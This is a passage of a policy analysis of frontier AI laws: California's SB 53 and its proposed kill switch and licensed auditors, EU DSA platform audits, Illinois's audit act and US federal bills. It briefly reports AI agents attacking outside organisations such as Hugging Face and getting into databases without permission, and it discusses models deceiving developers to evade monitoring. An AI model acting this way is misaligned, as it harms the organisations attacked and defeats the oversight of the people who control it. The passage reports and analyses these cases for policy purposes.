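The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two categories of company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two.

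A large frontier developer has to do the following:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The company reviews the framework every year and explains any material change within 30 days.
- Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, by the time of release. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
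- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that the company uses internally, normally every three months.

The duty to report on internal use improves on laws that apply only from release, since a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The framework requirement is weaker than it may seem. A developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but SB 53 doesn't require it to have its models assessed by outsiders. The law also lets the company choose its own thresholds, as in Britain and under the EU code.

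Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four types of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
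2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Hugging Face break-in probably wasn't any of these. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth type might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under the EU code, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to start a five-day deadline. CalMatters reports that advocates of tougher rules wanted California to lower its threshold for this reason.

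SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

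This protection matters because the state has few other ways to learn what happens inside a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law gives the state no right to inspect a model or run its own tests. Only large developers can incur the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue test.

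### An election deepfake campaign under SB 53

Nearly all of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm from a single incident in one of three ways. The table applies the definition to a political group that uses a frontier model to produce thousands of realistic fake videos and messages and narrowly swings a governor's election.

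| Part of the definition | The deepfake campaign |
|---|---|
| **Harm:** death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Not met. Nobody is hurt, and an election isn't property |
| **Way 1:** the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not met |
| **Way 2:** without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Not met. People direct the campaign, and lying about a candidate isn't on the list |
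| **Way 3:** the model evades the control of its developer or user | Not met. The model does what the group asks |

The law covers a risk only if it meets the harm test and involves at least one of the three ways, so a more harmful deepfake campaign would not easily qualify. If the fakes set off riots that killed 60 people, the campaign would meet the harm test, but the model would not have caused the deaths in any of the three ways. If an AI agent escaped its operators' control and ran the campaign by itself, the campaign would involve the third way, but a stolen election would still fail the harm test because it would cause no deaths or loss of property.

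Fraud comes closest to qualifying, because theft by false pretences is on the list. An autonomous agent that used a fake candidate to collect donations might qualify if it took more than $1 billion. A fraud of that size is hard to imagine, since sponsors spent about $187 million on all the AI ads that researchers counted in the 2026 midterms.

Legislators had been told about misinformation campaigns, which Bommasani and colleagues listed among the malicious uses of AI, alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but leaves out manipulation, which the EU code includes.

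There are reasons not to treat political persuasion as a catastrophe in the statute. Deaths and financial losses are much easier to count than distorted beliefs, and including persuasion would have invited the same free speech challenge that AB 2839 faced. But a duty to test how persuasive a model is and publish the result would restrict speech far less than a ban, and might well survive in court.

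California's laws do not cover the mass persuasion campaign described earlier. AB 2355 covers political committees' ads, and SB 53 covers physical and financial catastrophes. Neither requires anyone to assess whether a new model can persuade thousands of voters. This gap comes from how legislators defined the two subjects, so a single statute with the same definitions would have it too. A separate law on frontier models could have included manipulation, as the EU code does.

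Separate statutes had one practical advantage in California, since the litigation over political satire did not affect the frontier law. A court can often strike down part of a statute and leave the rest in force, and SB 53 contains a clause providing for this, but Mendez found nothing he could save in either deepfake law. Legislators who combine a legally risky rule with a safer one have to rely on a judge to preserve the safer one if the other is struck down.

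### The evidence dilemma and the first year of SB 53

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma combines Tim Wu's worry about regulating the wrong technology with Huw Price's worry about ignoring a possible disaster.

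SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose what they do. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues list the decisions that officials still have to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to prioritize.

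This is a sensible answer for risks that produce evidence before a catastrophe, such as a model that gets slightly better at cyberattacks every few months. It is less reassuring for a danger that might first appear as a disaster. Verification is also the weaker part of SB 53, because the law gives officials who receive a company's summary no power to repeat the test behind it.

The first year produced evidence, though it is unclear how much came from the law. Singer and colleagues point out that models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, which turned hypothetical risks into documented ones. But Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, and the main accounts of it came from OpenAI and independent researchers.

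Outsiders can't see any incident reports the state has received, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't owe its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due from the same date, as is the Department of Technology's first advice on whether to change the legal definitions. Until then, the most visible product of SB 53 is the documents companies publish. The law has also influenced legislation elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks.

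Several people behind the Carnegie study have ties to the companies or the state. Singer and Ian Klaus worked on the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify", so they were partly judging their own idea. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president until 2026, has moved to Anthropic, which backed SB 53 and must comply with it. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is now at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The study discloses these moves and says the work predates them.

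These connections are a reason to be careful with the study's favourable view of SB 53 as a "critical first step". They matter less for its criticisms, because the changes it recommends would mean more work and scrutiny for the companies that some contributors have joined. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

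### The recommendations of November 2026

Before the study appeared, on 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules by 16 November, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations. The subjects he gave the agencies included outside auditors and a kill switch, both of which came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

He released the result on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency had written it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, among them Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe the main proposals:

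- The state, and no longer each company, would set baseline safety standards. Licensed independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, so that a company couldn't choose its own.
- Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and would have to report more types of incident.
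- Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down. In an emergency, the state could order them to do it.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research.
- Contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection.

The proposal on assigning auditors responds to a problem that Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models, described to state senators in October. Auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. (Newsom had signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, that September.)

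To use the emergency power, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger has passed, and investigate afterwards.

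This would work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people have copies that the developer can't switch off. The state would also need staff who could recognise an emergency within hours, and under SB 53 its staff have mostly received summaries. Licensed auditors would help by giving regulators unredacted findings.

Newsom's change of position shows the evidence dilemma in practice. He rejected audits and a kill switch in 2024, partly because he wanted more evidence, and ordered officials to reconsider them after AI agents had broken into real organisations. As far as anyone knows, waiting did fairly little harm, because nobody died in those attacks. That was partly luck, and it is weak evidence of how much harm waiting will do next time. The old objection to size-based rules still needs an answer, because new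 standards for "large" developers will also miss a dangerous small model.

None of the main proposals deals with election deepfakes. California could use the new baseline standards to require tests for large-scale manipulation, which would fill part of the gap that SB 53 left. The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature acts on them, and its members could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any of them.

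## Mandatory audits of platforms in the EU and of AI developers in Illinois

Large online platforms in the European Union already have to hire outside auditors, as California's officials now want AI developers to do. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. The European audits mostly concern harms people already suffer, such as scams and election disinformation, while the Illinois audits concern only catastrophic risks. Both laws require companies to follow a procedure for finding and reducing risks, and to pay an outsider to check that they did. If this works, the same kind of law could cover both present and future risks.

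### The yearly cycle for large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess and reduce its risks and undergo an audit.

Under Article 34, the platform must identify and assess the "systemic risks" of its service. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* notes that the DSA lists categories of systemic risk without a general definition. One category is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Because this includes foreseeable effects, a platform has to consider fakes that nobody has made yet. It also has to do an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

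Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. It lists options, including marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to flag them, but platforms can choose other measures that work. Six weeks before the June 2024 European elections, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) added advice on elections. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the guidelines recommend that platforms make AI-generated content identifiable, for example through watermarks.

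Under Article 37, the platform pays an independent organisation to audit its compliance. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, platforms must publish the report within three months, and the Commission can use it to supervise them.

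This cycle is too slow for getting a particular video removed. Before Ireland's presidential election, Meta should have considered the risk of fake news bulletins close to the vote and decided how quickly its staff would act on a warning from the Electoral Commission. An auditor could have checked those plans, but probably months before or after the Connolly video appeared. The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removing an election fake.

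### What two rounds of audits found

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine *Compact*, covers the second round of audit reports, which platforms published in late 2025. Of the 21 platforms that published on time, 19 received a negative overall opinion. A single failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, and only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% in the first round. According to KPMG, platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to the content they reported and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on that duty.

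KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement. Its percentages add up to 100 without the cases in which an auditor gave no opinion, so they apparently exclude them. A platform can therefore improve the average by finding an auditor who gives no opinion.

The audits have been least informative about election risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors had mostly checked paperwork, asking whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure against it. An auditor who works like this could pass a platform that lists labelling as its measure against election deepfakes, without finding out how many deepfakes went unlabelled.

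Auditors gave no opinion on whether four platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, had met some of their duties under Articles 34 and 35, because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. An industry group of large accounting firms had advised its members to withhold opinions in many such cases, since the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Facebook's first audit, about a year before the Connolly video, gave no independent opinion on whether the platform was managing systemic risks properly.

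The exception was X, whose first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry's advice and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X counted this only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI thought it should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

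X declined to follow the recommendations, saying the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. This switch will have contributed a little to the fall in negative opinions that KPMG reported.

*The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy and another civil society group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the first two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they described and addressed threats to elections. The third round, covering 2025 to 2026, should be more specific, because auditors must now also check whether platforms keep their commitments under a code of conduct on disinformation. The code covers political advertising and support for fact-checkers, but it binds only platforms that have signed it,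 and X left in 2023.

### Enforcement by the Commission

Auditors can't punish anyone, so the DSA depends on the Commission to enforce it. By January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the platform and one with a fine.

The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after the investigation began, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each badge application. This matters for elections because a badge makes an impostor look genuine. But the decision didn't deal with X's management of systemic risks. The investigation into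 how X handled manipulated information was still open at the time, according to TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash*.

TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising archive by promising changes. The European Commission later provisionally found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks of addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?* on the Hungarian site Economx. The Commission had also opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 over Romania's presidential election, after the country's constitutional court annulled the first round.

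On 3 December 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Some of the ads used AI-made or altered content to show public figures praising investments they had never made. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that people in the EU had seen deceptive ads billions of times. According to the Commission, the risk from scam ads stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

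Meta rejects the findings. It says it removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Those figures don't show how many scams remained. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be over $12 billion. The part of the investigation into disinformation and political content continues, according to the Bulgarian outlet Fakti's *EC*.

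### The Illinois audit from 2028

Illinois passed its audit law, SB 315, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with support from AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. California legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 the year before.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same main definitions as California's SB 53. Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Catastrophic risk also has the same meaning, so an election deepfake campaign would again fall outside it.

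From 1 January 2028, such a company must hire an auditor every year. A company that grows into the category later has 90 days to hire one. The auditor checks whether the company has a safety framework that covers the required topics, whether it follows that framework, and whether it publishes the required reports on new models. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should compare what the company says with what it does.

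The auditor must be competent and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The company must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes or making copies.

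The final report must describe any important departures from the rules, the quality of the company's internal controls and the auditor's methods. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Under the Act, officials who ask for the report again get access "with redactions". The company can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, but it must say what kind of information is missing and why.

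There are good reasons to keep instructions for a cyberattack off a public website, but it is odd that the attorney general, the only person who can enforce the Act, may have to do so without the most important pages.

| | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an audit** | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly EU users | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue |
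| **Risks covered** | Elections, fundamental rights, public health and others | Catastrophic risk only |
| **Auditor's yardstick** | The DSA and any codes the platform has signed | The Act and the company's own framework |
| **Who pays** | The platform | The developer |
| **What the authorities receive** | The full report | A redacted report |
| **Maximum fine** | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |

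Meta takes in $3 million in revenue about every eight minutes, so a large company will probably worry more about an embarrassing report than about a fine of that size.

### New York and California

Like California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act relies on published safety practices and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as an obligation with "no analog in California or New York law", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point.

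California has started by regulating AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 mainly proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify the safety of AI models. Developers could volunteer for verification and would get some protection from injury lawsuits in return. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and let the public report misconduct by them. Neither proposal required developers to hire an auditor. Newsom signed both bills in September 2026, two months before his officials recommended compulsory testing by licensed organisations.

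A register of auditors is useful if a later law makes audits compulsory, because the state will already know who is qualified. Protection from lawsuits is riskier, because developers who can get it from a private verifier have a reason to look for the most lenient one.

### Why an audit can reach systems that do not yet exist

If a law passed in 2023 had required developers to test whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, they would still have had good reason to run that test in 2026. But the test would not have revealed that a group of AI agents might break into Hugging Face. Legislators would have had to predict that danger and require another test.

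The Illinois Act instead requires a framework like the one in SB 53. The framework applies to all of a company's frontier models and must address the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. An auditor in 2030 can check whether the company followed its framework for a model that nobody has started training as of today.

The DSA is good evidence that legislation of this kind can cover technology released after it is adopted. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Commission could still use it to ask platforms to deal with generative AI in the 2024 elections and to accuse Meta of mishandling AI-made scams in 2026. Compact notes that the DSA's practical scope has expanded substantially since 2022 without formal amendments.

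But a rule can cover a new harm without reducing it. If the Commission is right about Meta, the company carried out the required assessment four times, identified scam ads each time and left the risk largely as it was. An auditor who checked only that the assessment existed would have passed Meta every year. A useful audit also has to test whether the procedure worked, for example by counting how many known scam ads got through.

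A company also has to recognise when a new product calls for the procedure. Albert's example of a platform missing this step is TikTok, which had to withdraw its rewards programme, TikTok Lite, from the EU. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to make an extra assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should already have had one. In Illinois, the developer itself describes how it decides whether a changed model is different enough to need a new public report.

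An audit can therefore cover a future system only if the company is large enough to fall under the law, the danger fits the law's definition of risk, and someone notices that the system needs checking. In Illinois, a small company with a very persuasive model would not meet the first two conditions.

### Omissions in the company's own framework

A developer might commit in its framework to adding safeguards if a model answers 90% of a set of biology questions correctly. If a new model scores 85% and the developer releases it without those safeguards, the auditor would find that the developer followed its framework, even if most biologists would have set the limit at 60%. If the framework has no test for some other route to a catastrophe, the auditor may have nothing to compare the developer's conduct with.

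The Illinois penalties make this worse because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so it is legally safer to promise less. This may help explain why AI companies were comfortable with the bill, although they could equally have supported it because they expected to pass a demanding audit or wanted their rivals to face one.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes that auditors judge a company against applicable regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of simply confirming the company's choices. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Audits of social effects would deal with harm that is already happening, which the Illinois Act leaves out.

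Illinois takes a small step in this direction by requiring each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. An auditor could point out that a framework mentions a standard but doesn't follow it. But according to the paper, auditing needs a meaningful set of standards, which an auditor can't supply alone. A legislature could fix the worst omissions fairly easily by naming a minimum list of risks, as the EU code for general-purpose models does, while leaving the list open for new ones.

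An external standard is not enough if it is vague. DSA auditors judge platforms against the law itself, yet Albert found that the lack of clear benchmarks left platforms largely free to set the standard for their own risk management. FTI's audit of X suggests that most auditors could have gone further than they did, since it judged the substance of one X policy under the same law that FTI's competitors found too unclear for firm conclusions.

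### The company pays the auditor

An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be polite. X's change of auditor shows how the problem can arise even without a bribe or a fee tied to the result. The platform had a critical auditor, replaced it with one that was likely to say less, and broke no rule by doing so. (BDO's British arm had also just received a £6.5 million fine for faking audit evidence, in a case unconnected with X.)

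The Illinois ban on financial interests and conditional fees wouldn't prevent a developer from replacing its auditor every year without giving a reason. It is also unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest", whereas the DSA expressly restricts related consulting work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses the objection by recommending that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. It also proposes a body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably gain from compulsory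 audits, but these proposals would also put their own profession under more supervision.

Experimental evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In a two-year field experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit although the true level was usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

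This supports the Californian proposal that state officials assign auditors to AI companies. It may not fully apply to AI audits, because a second inspector can't check a judgement about whether a company took a risk seriously as easily as they can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Random checks would work better for the parts of an AI audit that involve repeatable tests.

### Access, standards and findings that go out of date

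How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It says the two highest levels aren't feasible yet.

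The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of access. Its access rule refers to "materials", which may not include permission to run new tests on a model. An auditor who can only read documents can confirm that the company did a test and recorded the result. To learn whether the test was any good, the auditor would probably need to repeat it, or at least question the people who designed it. The best evidence that outsiders improve safety comes from direct testing. The paper cites cases in which British and American government testers found problems that developers then fixed before release.

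The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are detailed for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI. Accounting firms know how to examine internal controls but may not understand models, while the organisations that test models have less experience of formal audits, so the paper suggests that they work together. Without a common standard, two competent auditors could still disagree about what it means to comply "substantially" with a framework.

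The last difficulty is that annual audits are too infrequent for AI models, which companies change constantly. They suit things that change slowly, such as whether the safety team has the power to stop a release. The paper warns that some conclusions may be misleading within days or weeks. It therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the parts that change fastest.

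Illinois does not require independent checks between annual audits. If an auditor finishes in March and the company releases a much more capable model in April, the company still has to publish its own report on that model, but the next audit could be almost a year away.

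## United States federal rules, from the 2023 executive order to the bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a national version of the Illinois audit law or any other law on frontier models. But for almost 15 months, the United States had federal rules on both present and future AI risks under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three months after the Senate hearing.

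For severe risks, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company had to tell the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The company had to explain how it protected the model from theft and hand over the results of any red teaming, though the order did not require red teaming. Until official guidance was ready, the results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, replicate itself, or use tools to "influence real or virtual events", a phrase vague enough to include elections.

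The same order also dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. It directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling and detecting AI-made content, and other agencies to explain how landlords, federal contractors and benefits offices could avoid discriminating when they used AI.

The order covered the full range of AI risks, but only the part on severe risks put new duties on private developers. Civil rights law already applied to employers and landlords, so the agencies mostly had to explain how it worked when software made the decision. No comparable law existed for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The difference in duties therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Biden cared less about discrimination.

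### What the order achieved before its revocation

Developers had begun reporting test results by January 2024. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on generative AI in July and a report on marking and detecting synthetic content in November. The housing department explained how fair housing law applied to software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department issued similar guidance on federal contractors' hiring. The White House budget office told agencies to stop using AI systems that affected people's rights or safety unless they added safeguards.

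The administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models, and in late 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly examined one model from each company.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report test results. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later, Congress had still not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. According to CSIS, Trump's main aim was to win the AI race against China, and his administration treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle to that.

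### The Take It Down Act, a law for one present harm

Congress did pass a law on sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. By the summer of 2026, the act was the only AI bill this Congress had passed, according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

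Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the act's two main sponsors, had doubted at the 2023 hearing that labels on election fakes would be enough. Her law doesn't help with those fakes, because a fake of a candidate withdrawing from a race isn't an intimate image. Extending the same deadline to election fakes wouldn't be enough either. The Slovak audio appeared two days before the vote, so Facebook could have met a 48-hour deadline by deleting it on election day.

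A shorter deadline for political content would strengthen an existing objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would delete lawful images to be safe, since the act doesn't require them to hear from the person who posted the image. Most people will accept a few wrongful removals to get rid of sexual images quickly, but they may be less willing to accept the removal of a genuine image of a politician taking a bribe.

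### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

In 2026 the Trump administration became more interested in testing. On 2 June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models. Hatheway (2026) had already criticized the idea in May, arguing in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

The government had plenty of influence anyway. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched the model widely only after the administration approved it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The weakness of this arrangement is that neither companies nor the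 public can know what will lead to an approval or a refusal.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

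A company could meet that deadline by hiring a lenient auditor and showing it very little, and the government couldn't fine a company that missed the deadline. After the events of June, most companies would probably comply anyway to avoid further action by the White House. But if the next president loses interest in the accord, the accord will have about as little effect as Biden's order has now.

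### One draft divided among the committees

A law would be harder to undo than an executive order. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first serious attempt at one, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its provisions ranged from safety rules for the largest models to teacher training, and included extra penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials.

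*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split their AI legislation into 11 bills and sent each to the House committee responsible for its subject. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

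A broad AI bill needs many committees to agree, so its sponsors had good reason to split it up. This is a more ordinary reason for separate AI laws than any in the 2023 dispute, and it didn't require anyone to decide that future risks were more or less important than present ones.

The June draft also divided power between the federal government and the states. For three years, states could not have regulated how companies develop AI models, but they could still have regulated how people use them. General laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have stayed in force, so a state could still have punished a biased employer. But Trahan's office named parts of California's law on watermarking AI content among the rules that the draft would override. The developer has to build in a watermark, even though its purpose is to help people who come across a fake much later. States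 could still have regulated deepfakes, but they would have lost watermarking requirements as a tool against them.

### The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

By early December 2026 there were three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. The table is based mainly on their comparison.

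| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat), in its revised form |
| **Models** | Frontier models | Advanced models | Frontier models; above 10^26 operations in the July version |
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
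| **Safety standards** | Set by the government and binding | Government approval before release | No binding federal standards |
| **Power to block** | The commerce secretary can stop a release or issue an emergency order | A model can't be released without approval | The commerce secretary can suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

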